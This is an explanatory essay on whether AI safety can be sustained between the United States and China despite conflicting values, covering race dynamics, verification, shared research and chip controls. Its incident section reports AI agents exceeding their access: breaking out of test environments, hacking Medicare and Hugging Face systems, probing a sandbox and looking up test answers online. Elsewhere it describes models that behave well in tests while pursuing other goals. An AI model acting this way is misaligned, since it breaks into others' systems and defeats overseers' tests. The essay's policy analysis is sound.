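# Whether AI safety can be sustained when states hold conflicting values

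## What AI safety asks of states, and how value conflict could undo it

AI safety is the effort to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse or loss of human control. Much of this work happens inside companies, where engineers test their models and restrict what the models can do. Governments can require such precautions, drop them, or agree on them with other governments. The governments that matter most, those of the United States and China, disagree about liberty, authority and the proper order of the world. Researchers are sharply divided on whether precautions on AI can last between states with such different values.

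The heaviest demands concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), agreed by representatives of 28 countries, including the US and China, and of the European Union, defines it similarly and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern. The frontier keeps moving, and other developers follow close behind. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) puts open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones.

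Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It would require a system able to undermine its overseers, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives the system enough access to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), by contrast, finds such scenarios only weakly plausible, though it still recommends that governments keep watching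 for them.

One state's carelessness can harm all the others because AI systems, and the damage they do, cross borders easily. In a small example from June 2026, the precautions of the American company OpenAI failed to stop one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) from breaking into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reaching non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. The damage seems to have been slight. In SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), the prime minister said officials believed the agent had not reached personal information.

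Open-weight models make the problem worse, since nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. The extreme case is superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all tasks. If such a system escaped control, it could spread copies of itself through the internet and would be very unlikely to stay in the country that built it.

### Values, interests and beliefs

Much of the quarrel between Washington and Beijing is not a clash of values, though people often describe all of it as one. The difference matters because evidence can settle some disputes and bargaining can settle others, but neither does much to resolve a disagreement about what is right.

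A value conflict is a disagreement about what is good or right that would remain even if both sides agreed on the facts. China and the United States have such a conflict over political speech. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system. The US Constitution protects an American who calls for the ruling party's removal. An American and a Chinese official could read the same chatbot transcript, agree on its content and how many people will see it, and still disagree about whether the company should have blocked it.

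States can have conflicting interests without disagreeing about values. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China wants the chips. Two governments with identical constitutions could have the same dispute, because computing power brings military and commercial advantages whatever its owner believes. Governments can also change their positions on such issues without changing their values. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls, for instance by letting the chipmaker Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

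Whether China is racing to build superintelligence, by contrast, is a question of fact that better intelligence gathering could, in principle, answer. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop human-level general AI. Rendall and colleagues find little in China's public statements or conduct to suggest that it is racing. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that American-linked actors have constructed the story of a race almost entirely by themselves.

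In practice, disagreements over values, facts and interests are hard to separate. An American official who abhors one-party rule will more readily believe that Beijing is racing, and some technology firms may exaggerate the threat because they profit from it. New evidence or a better offer could therefore settle some disputes that sound like clashes of values.

### What it means for safety to last

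Sustaining AI safety is harder than announcing precautions, because the precautions have to stay in place through a change of government, a shift in power between states and a jump in what AI can do.

Governments can disrupt AI safety work even when their public's values have presumably not changed much, as in the US early in 2025. Weeks after a new administration took office, its cost-cutting body, the Department of Government Efficiency, targeted all probationary federal employees for dismissal. According to Rendall and colleagues, this meant dismissing most of the federal staff who worked on AI, including AI safety.

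Shifts in power also test an agreement, because a state that accepted limits while it was behind or level may see little reason to keep them once it pulls ahead. With AI, it may not be clear who is ahead. Inspectors cannot count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and tests of what a model can do are imprecise, so two governments could each conclude that they had pulled ahead.

A jump in AI ability can make a rule ineffective even if its wording stays the same. Suppose states agree to cap the number of advanced chips that any developer may use. Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms are likely to let developers build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. The cap would then offer no protection, even if everyone kept to it.

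### Three routes from value conflict to failure

States may disagree about what counts as safe, including what counts as a harm and how much risk is worth taking. A government that fears political unrest may consider a chatbot unsafe if it criticises the ruling party, while one that prizes free speech may consider it harmful to filter out that criticism. Two governments could also agree that a model carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe but disagree about whether faster medical research justifies the risk. The states at Bletchley left room for such differences when they accepted that countries might classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks".

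Differences between official definitions are weak evidence of a value conflict. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* reports that the Korea AI Safety Institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. South Korea and the US are allied democracies, so this difference more likely comes from how they read the evidence or allocate scarce staff than from conflicting values.

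Whatever its source, disagreement about safety can let the least cautious party decide for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Suppose that a planned system is dangerous, that five states could build it, and that each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. That figure results from honest error alone, and it rises if the states also differ in how much danger they will accept, because the most permissive standard prevails.

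States may also cut precautions because they fear living under a rival's values, even when both sides agree on how dangerous a system is. Careful development takes longer, so a government that believes its rival is close behind can gain time by testing less. Whether it does so depends on how it ranks the possible outcomes. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and argue that officials who think defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control of AI. Modellers of AI races express this ranking as a number called enmity, which runs from 0, when a rival's safe victory is as good as one's own, to 1, when it is as bad as disaster.

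It is hard to tell how much of this pressure comes from conflicting values, since companies in the same country also loosen restraints to beat one another without any such conflict. Opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors, but that argument fits a fear of lost markets or lost military power as well as it fits a fear of Chinese values. A clash of values plausibly raises the stakes of losing. A government that expects defeat to mean life under a hostile order has more reason to gamble than a company that can lose a market and try again with its next product.

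Finally, a state may attack a rival whose AI works safely but serves values the attacker rejects. Alignment means making AI act as intended, but it leaves open whose intentions count. Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If a government builds a superintelligence that does exactly what the government wants, a rival that rejects its values has more to fear than if the system were less obedient. The rival might try to cripple the system by cyberattack, or bomb the data centres, before the government gains a decisive advantage.

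Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop its AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not work, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so a strike would risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. But they also recall that the US ran such a risk in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think an attack would be more likely if the rival's AI were visibly improving at great speed. The two powers could also clash over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and whose status China disputes. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the Intelligence Rising role-playing games, the losing bloc often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI, although the players faced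 no real danger in doing so.

Most of this reasoning is about power, and a state might fear any rival with a decisive advantage. But power alone does not explain which countries a state fears. The political scientist Alexander Wendt observed in 1995 that 500 British nuclear weapons threaten the United States less than five North Korean ones. This is partly because Britain is an American ally, and shared values are probably part of the reason for that alliance.

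### The security dilemma and value lock-in

Fear can also grow between states that want only to be left alone. John Herz, a scholar of international relations, named this pattern the security dilemma in 1950. One state takes steps to protect itself. Another cannot be sure that those steps are defensive, so it takes similar steps, and the first state treats this response as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis, who developed the idea in 1978, argued that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and outsiders cannot tell which one a state is preparing for.

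AI may both favour attackers and make defence hard to tell from attack. Some analysts warn that it could help attackers to invent biological weapons or to find the submarines that carry an opponent's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat such methods, even if superintelligence were behind them. The second problem is harder to dismiss, because the same general-purpose model can help to repair software or to break into it, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. An American programme meant only to keep pace could therefore look to China like a bid for dominance. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may not be racing now, but could feel compelled to start if the American story of a race takes hold.

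All of this can begin without a value conflict, but a value conflict makes it harder to stop, because a government will be slow to accept assurances from another whose whole system it considers illegitimate.

Value lock-in raises the stakes further, because AI could entrench one set of values so deeply that later generations could not change it. Past regimes weakened because rulers died, soldiers refused to fire on crowds, or people could see others living differently across the border. AI could remove these checks. Software does not age, automated police and armies would not depend on anyone's willingness to obey, and a state with a decisive lead might leave no rival for its people to compare it with. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, given how superintelligence could strengthen coercion and manipulation. They add that an American monopoly could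 also empower dictators at home, so winning the race might not protect the values that motivated it.

Lock-in changes the old Cold War calculation. Someone who in 1960 preferred communist rule to nuclear war could hope that the regime would eventually fall, as regimes in Eastern Europe did within about thirty years. If defeat could be permanent, there is no such hope, and it becomes easier to justify cutting precautions or attacking first.

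### Why states cannot wait for their values to converge

National values change, but mostly over decades. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the World Values Survey, traced much of the change to younger generations gradually replacing older ones. AI is moving faster. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In the 2023 survey, the forecast was much slower, with a 50 per cent chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, but even that is only about one generation away. Any agreement on AI will therefore have to work between states whose values are roughly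 those they hold today.

Diplomacy has not shown whether AI safety can be sustained when states hold conflicting values. The US and China both took part in the Bletchley summit in 2023, and both stayed out of a declaration on human control of AI that 20 countries and the European Union signed in September 2026. The debate divides into four positions. Some hold that a shared danger is enough, because no state gains when a rival loses control of its AI, whatever their values. Others think safety depends on democracies keeping the lead in AI, which would give them time to take precautions and the power to set terms for everyone else. A third group, including Gruetzemacher and colleagues, thinks states with rival political systems must first give each other an autonomy guarantee, a promise that neither will use AI to overthrow or absorb the other. A fourth group maintains that agreements last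 only when states share values, since a truce based on the balance of power will end when that balance shifts.

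## The view that a shared danger is enough

People who think a shared danger is enough argue that states need only a common wish to keep AI under human control, and can disagree about everything else, including what a good future looks like. An American official may want a world of liberal democracies, and a Chinese official may want the Communist Party to govern for another century, but neither gets what they want if an AI system escapes human control.

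This view is attractive mainly because it requires little of governments. They do not have to trust or admire each other, because each takes precautions for its own sake. These precautions should also last, since a state still has an interest in surviving after an election changes its government or relations with a rival worsen.

The best-known holders of this view are the scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), Tsinghua's Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started the series with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in October 2023, and the fifth meeting took place in London in 2026. Gardels's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues to the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War,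 and influenced several arms treaties.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a meeting of scientists in Venice, calls on states to keep work on AI safety separate from their competition over what AI can do. National authorities would register advanced models, report incidents and agree on warning signs and emergency plans. Before releasing a model above a set level of ability, developers would have to make a strong case that it is safe. Governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research on safety and on verification, which means checking that another party is keeping an agreement without relying on its word. None of this requires states to share a view of liberty or authority. The scientists expected national rules to vary, and asked only that states make them comparable and recognise one another's.

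### AI safety as a global public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and nobody can stop others from using it. Street lighting is a local example. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as global ones. Ocean fish stocks don't qualify because each catch leaves fewer fish, nor do satellite networks, whose owners can refuse access. AI safety seems to qualify. If engineers in California stop a dangerous system from escaping, people in Beijing and Lagos are safer too, and nobody can withhold that protection from them.

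Everyone benefits from a public good whether or not they paid for it, so each is tempted to let others pay. This free-rider problem would arise even between two friendly democracies. Suppose a safety programme costs $10 billion and would be worth $6 billion to each of two states. Together they would gain $2 billion, but either would lose $4 billion by paying alone, so both may wait for the other and leave the programme unfunded.

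The problem disappears if one state values the programme at more than its full cost. A state that valued it at $11 billion, for example, would gain by paying for all of it, even if the other state contributed nothing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues think the great powers may be such a group on AI safety, though they warn that powers acting separately could still push each other into a race.

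Whether a shared danger is enough depends largely on how a particular protection works. Some protections depend on total effort, as when many countries had to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Others need only one success. If someone found a method for proving that a system is safe, everyone could use it. Still others are only as strong as the weakest link. A disease can spread from one country that fails to monitor it, and one careless developer could undo everyone else's precautions. Rivals should find the single discovery easiest, since one state can make it without help, and weakest-link protection harder, since no state can take precautions on a rival's behalf.

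### Why losing control would defeat every side

Rendall and colleagues see three risks in a race to superintelligence. The first is that the United States could lose, since at most one side can win. The second is war. A race could provoke a pre-emptive attack, and it would also speed up the automation of weapons, shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and tempt weaker nuclear powers to let AI decide when to launch. They point out that the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. The third is loss of control over the AI, which would harm the winner of the race as well.

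The argument for a shared danger applies whoever builds the system. Developers train AI by rewarding its behaviour, but they cannot see the reasons for that behaviour, and many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. A system could therefore behave well in tests and pursue something else once in use. Whatever its goal, it would be more likely to succeed if it had more resources and no one could switch it off. It could harm people without hating them, which Stephen Hawking compared to an engineer flooding an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

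If this is right, an American superintelligence and a Chinese one could fail in the same way. Training could give either system an aim other than the values its makers intended, whether those came from the US Constitution or China's "core socialist values", and people would be unable to correct a system far more capable than themselves.

The argument relies on the system's goals conflicting with human ones, and Rendall and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether they would. They quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded in 2023 that it was hard to be extremely confident either way. But they think it would be foolish to ignore a possible threat to human survival, even if one suspects it is unfounded.

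They argue that racing makes the danger worse, drawing on *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum. A race would leave less time to learn how to align AI, divert money and researchers from that work, and encourage secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder. The benefit of winning may also be smaller than racers think, because spies could soon wipe out a lead.

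Rendall and colleagues are cautious about proposals for an international agency or monopoly for superintelligence, which would face some of the obstacles that defeated plans for international control of atomic energy. They have more hope for safety research, because no state gains if its rival loses control. A state that discovered how to align superintelligence could make everyone safer by giving the method away, and would have good reason to do so, much as the US told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As a first step, they suggest bringing Chinese experts into existing forums on AI safety.

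Loss of control would be a disaster for every government, but not every government will necessarily put avoiding it first. One that fears defeat almost as much may still risk losing control.

### Which research rivals could share

Even governments that accept the argument may hesitate to work with an adversary. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four risks. Joint research might make AI more capable everywhere, including in dangerous ways. It might help the rival more than the government's own side. It might reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, for instance if researchers had to describe a power grid's weak points to study how AI could attack it. It might also give the rival a chance to commit sabotage, such as by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

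They apply these four tests to four areas in which people have already begun or proposed cooperation. The table condenses their judgements.

| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Extra help to the rival | Exposure of secrets | Opening for sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely in most cases | Avoidable if checks cover only known claims | Possible, especially during inspections | Hidden flaws could let a cheat pass |
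| Shared protocols | Very low | Minimal | Low if they avoid security topics | No direct route, but states may bend standards |
| Infrastructure | Possible, though perhaps small | Possible, but hard to hide | Depends on what it builds on | Considerable |
| Evaluations | Unlikely directly | Real for some testing techniques | High for topics such as cyberattack | Low for shared tests, higher for joint testing |

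Verification suits cooperation between rival states because it confirms a claim without revealing much else. Checking a developer's statement that it used a particular dataset reveals far less than finding out what data went into its model, which could reveal a great deal about how the developer works. The main worry is that a state helping to design the checking method could hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

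Shared protocols are written procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident, rules on who must report what to whom, or standards for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) from theft. They mostly record what all sides already know, so sharing them reveals little. But they are easier to politicise than research, and states have used standards bodies to favour their own companies.

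Infrastructure and evaluations are harder to share safely. A shared computing centre for safety research could also be used to train dangerous models. Evaluators try to find the most a model can do, and their methods can work just as well for developers. Telling language models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Testing models for bias would reveal much less than testing them for skill at cyberattacks.

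Such cooperation could build on existing ties. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China than with those in any other foreign country, although most of their papers have no foreign co-author. However, Bucknall and colleagues ranked areas of cooperation by risk and did not set out to measure the benefits. They rank verification and protocols as the least risky largely because rivals can work on them while telling each other little, which does not show that this work would do the most to prevent a catastrophe.

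### Evidence from the incidents of 2026

Until recently, the common danger was mostly a prediction. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) recounts how an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Rendall and colleagues treat the case as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules to get a reward.

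Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases like OpenAI's, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic's staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) mentions a similar breach at Meta.

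These companies compete and have different safety practices, so the pattern is probably partly due to how developers now train agents, not just to one firm's carelessness. That is what one would expect if the danger is shared. But all three companies are American, and none of the cases was a loss of control in the strict sense, where regaining control would be extremely difficult or impossible.

The closest Chinese case is milder and more disputed. Frontier Security, an American company, was testing the cyber skills of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案* (2026) that the model probed its network settings, found that it could reach some websites and looked up the answers on public platforms such as GitHub. It did not need to attack anyone to get the answers, which were freely available,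 and it did not do so.

*Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes the argument that followed. Frontier Security accepted that the test environment had a security gap, but said that Kimi K3 lacked the restraints usual in other leading models. The environment used default settings from software by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute called the company's claims about the software inaccurate and irresponsible, and said that users have to configure it themselves. The contested test, run by a private firm, suggests that a Chinese agent, too, will take an unintended route to its goal if someone leaves one open. But a single test of this kind cannot show that Chinese models are as dangerous as American ones, let alone more so.

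Chinese developers have given similar warnings. Thorbecke cites a paper co-written by DeepSeek's chief executive that describes agents' behaviour as potentially "untrustworthy". This may be better evidence than the Kimi K3 test, since a company has little to gain from exaggerating the faults of its own products.

### Do governments see the same danger?

Governments may not agree that a danger is shared, even when it is. Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and regards calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks Americans were debating, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel those risks.

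Governments elsewhere have other priorities too. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations on AI that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Most groups put safety first, but governments were the only group to put capacity-building first. At the meeting that followed, the American speaker stressed adoption, economic growth and liberty.

States can also agree on words but mean different things by them. Chinese President Xi Jinping has spoken publicly of losing control of AI, but according to DigiChina's *Forum*, it is unclear whether China's leaders mean what safety researchers mean. An essay published in the Communist Party's main theory journal a day before Xi's speech seemed to take a broader view of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. An American engineer and a Chinese official could both endorse "human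 control" while the engineer was thinking of a shutdown switch and the official of human judgement and power across society.

Defenders of the view can reply that much of this dispute is about facts, so evidence can change it. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, issued in September 2026, refers to a "self-accelerating trend" in AI and calls for vigilance over whether it could exceed human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers were warning about. aisafetychina's *Special Edition* reports that Zheng Nanning, an expert who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves.

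Governments also do not have to agree on the odds of catastrophe. If one puts them at 1 per cent and another at 20 per cent, both should accept a precaution that is justified at 1 per cent. Measures that require little sacrifice, such as incident reports, easily pass that test. A halt of several years might not, so the disagreement matters more when reducing the danger requires greater sacrifices.

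The IDAIS scientists seem to have adapted to this. Their 2026 London Declaration began with cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, threats that governments already recognise. The scientists expected groups with very little technical skill to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They presented these threats as a warning of a later challenge, loss of control.

Distrust of whoever gives the warning is harder to remove. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) argues for taking Anthropic's warning seriously without letting it become a pretext for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Xu's remark points to a worse problem. If developers must get close to the danger before they believe in it, governments may agree only when little time is left to act.

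### When safety research makes AI more capable

Blomquist and colleagues describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer often also makes it more powerful. Researchers who understand what is happening inside a model can use that knowledge to catch dangerous plans or to build a better model. A state that shares its safety research may therefore help its rival build more powerful AI.

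One answer is to share selectively. Blomquist and colleagues list work that states can largely separate from capability, including monitoring tools, incident procedures, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. They also suggest passing some findings through trusted intermediaries, who could share a safety method without its sensitive details. Bucknall and colleagues' preference for verification and protocols follows the same logic.

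However, alignment research, on which Rendall and colleagues place so much hope, is among the work that Blomquist and colleagues consider hard to separate. The nuclear locks are an imperfect precedent because they made Soviet warheads less likely to go off without permission but no more powerful. A method for making AI reliably do what its owner wants would make it safer and also far more useful to that owner.

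A shared danger gives rival governments a reason to cooperate, but conflicting values can give them a strong reason not to. A government that could live with its rival's success will hardly mind if shared research makes the rival's AI somewhat better. A government that dreads life under the rival's system may refuse to share the research that would do most to prevent a common disaster.

### Who bears the cost

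States can agree that a danger is real and still disagree about who should bear the burden of preventing it. Developing countries fear that safety rules will slow their access to a technology that richer countries already have. They raised the same complaint about limits on carbon emissions, and the UN climate convention responded with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have a duty to act but some must do more than others. A similar problem arises with companies, which may spend less on safety if they must share every advance they make.

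Disputes over how to share the burden of AI safety are weak evidence that states need common values. Countries with similar values often have such disputes, and they settle many of them by bargaining. When the burden is research funding, one rich state might even find it worthwhile to pay for all of it.

Restraint is different because if the US slowed its AI development to allow more testing and China did not, the US would lose ground. Blomquist and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off putting safety first but each fears that the other will press ahead. Neither state can solve this by being rich or generous, because each would need to see that the other had slowed down. Bucknall and colleagues found in 2025 that methods for verifying how much computing power a developer uses were still at an early stage.

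## The view that safety depends on democracies keeping the lead

If neither government can see whether the other has slowed down, restraint depends on trust. Some people think the values of democracies and autocracies are too different for them to trust each other. They want the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China in AI, so that democracies have time to make their systems safe and can bargain with Beijing from a position of strength.

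Part of their distrust comes from how the Chinese state works. An American company that broke a safety agreement would risk lawsuits, hearings in Congress and leaks to newspapers. A Chinese company answers to a party that controls the courts and the press, so outsiders would be less likely to find out if it cheated.

They also fear what the Communist Party would do with the technology. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes Claude, warns that AI could end authoritarian rulers' dependence on human enforcers. In Xinjiang, in western China, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring. Anthropic expects frontier AI to make such repression cheaper and far more pervasive, in China and in the countries that buy its technology.

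This conflict is about values as well as power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants democracies to share chips freely with one another and deny them to adversaries, so he does not object to other countries having powerful AI as such. Most of the democracies likely to take part are also American allies, which makes the two motives hard to separate. His trust in Beijing is limited. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) describes a television interview in which Amodei conceded only that the United States and China could probably agree to ban using AI to make bioterrorism weapons.

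### Amodei's argument from 2024 to 2026

Amodei first set out the strategy, which he called an "entente", in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, scale up quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

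A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and many people concluded that American chip controls had failed. Amodei wrote an essay defending the controls. He told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that commentators had misread the model because they had not noticed costs falling across the whole industry.

Amodei's next long essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), focused more on the dangers. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026) quotes him calling China the country most likely to surpass the US in AI, and writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." He also named AI companies, including by implication his own, as the next tier of risk. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to outpace autocracies while taking enough care to avoid a catastrophe.

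In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a detailed programme for the entente. Members would coordinate their safety rules, defend one another against hostile AI and reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit other countries that met its standards. Amodei thought the military stakes were enormous, and compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War.

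The biggest change came in September, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked the industry to slow down. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote, "Global pacing will require cooperation with China."

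In 2024 Amodei wanted the coalition to scale up quickly and to share the benefits with China only if it gave up the contest. By September 2026 he wanted the leading companies to slow down and thought worldwide pacing was impossible without China. He still believed that autocracies must not get ahead and that the US should restrict China's access to chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, called for coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

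The lead now also served to give democracies time to work on safety. Amodei wrote in September that any American slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, because a longer slowdown would let Chinese projects pull ahead.

### Other arguments for staying ahead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He expected superintelligence to matter so much militarily that a lead of even a few months could be decisive. He argued that a two-year lead would leave room for caution, while a two-month lead would leave very little. He was especially worried about spies, because a stolen model could erase the lead overnight.

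Aschenbrenner also described how the race might end. Once it was clear that the US would win, it would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. This plan relies on the US being able to control what it builds. The Future of Life Institute, which argues against racing, quotes Aschenbrenner's admission that controlling AI much smarter than people is "an unsolved technical problem".

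By contrast, President Trump played down calls for a slowdown in September 2026 and said that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). He has also argued that stricter regulation could let China overtake the US. *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes Trump's side against Amodei. If winning is the goal, any month of caution is a setback. Amodei and Aschenbrenner, however, value a lead partly because it lets the leader be cautious without falling behind.

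Many people who argue for winning also have a financial interest in the argument. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology and defence companies warning of China while seeking lighter regulation or more military spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Anthropic has an interest too, since chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors. These interests are a reason to check the argument's premises, though they don't make it wrong. It assumes that democracies can keep a lead, that they will use it for safety, and that the values of whoever leads will stay good.

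### Can democracies keep a lead?

The case for chip export controls starts from the fact that companies in the US and allied countries make the best chips and the machines needed to produce them. More computing power lets a developer run more experiments and find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. As AI does more of the research, the developer with the most chips should pull further ahead. Anthropic cites an analysis that projected Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027.

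Anthropic expects the gap to last because Chinese chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. It cites a study's estimate that, with tighter restrictions, the US would have roughly 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

Comparing what Huawei and Nvidia make does not show how much computing power developers in each country can use, because Chinese developers do not rely only on Chinese chips and some use computers abroad. The Financial Times, cited by Anthropic, reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in South-East Asia. The controls do not prevent this because they cover the sale of chips, not their remote use.

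So far, America's large lead in hardware has produced only a modest lead in models. Anthropic puts American systems at least several months ahead, and thinks the lead would be longer if Chinese developers followed the rules. Besides renting computers abroad, they obtain smuggled chips. US prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and training their own models on those answers, a technique called distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called similar accusations by US agencies groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation.

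Anthropic thinks the US and its allies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they closed these routes. Closing them would require much better enforcement than they have managed so far. Chinese developers might also stay close anyway, because they are good at making do with fewer chips. Anthropic replies that finding better algorithms takes a lot of computing power too. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories give this some support by naming the chip shortage as one of their main constraints.

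Having better models might not be enough. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that the US could have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. An advantage matters when it lets one side do something the other cannot counter, such as disabling the other's weapons by cyberattack. Anthropic accepts part of this. In its worse scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still slightly behind, but China gains an advantage by putting them to use faster and selling them cheaply around the world.

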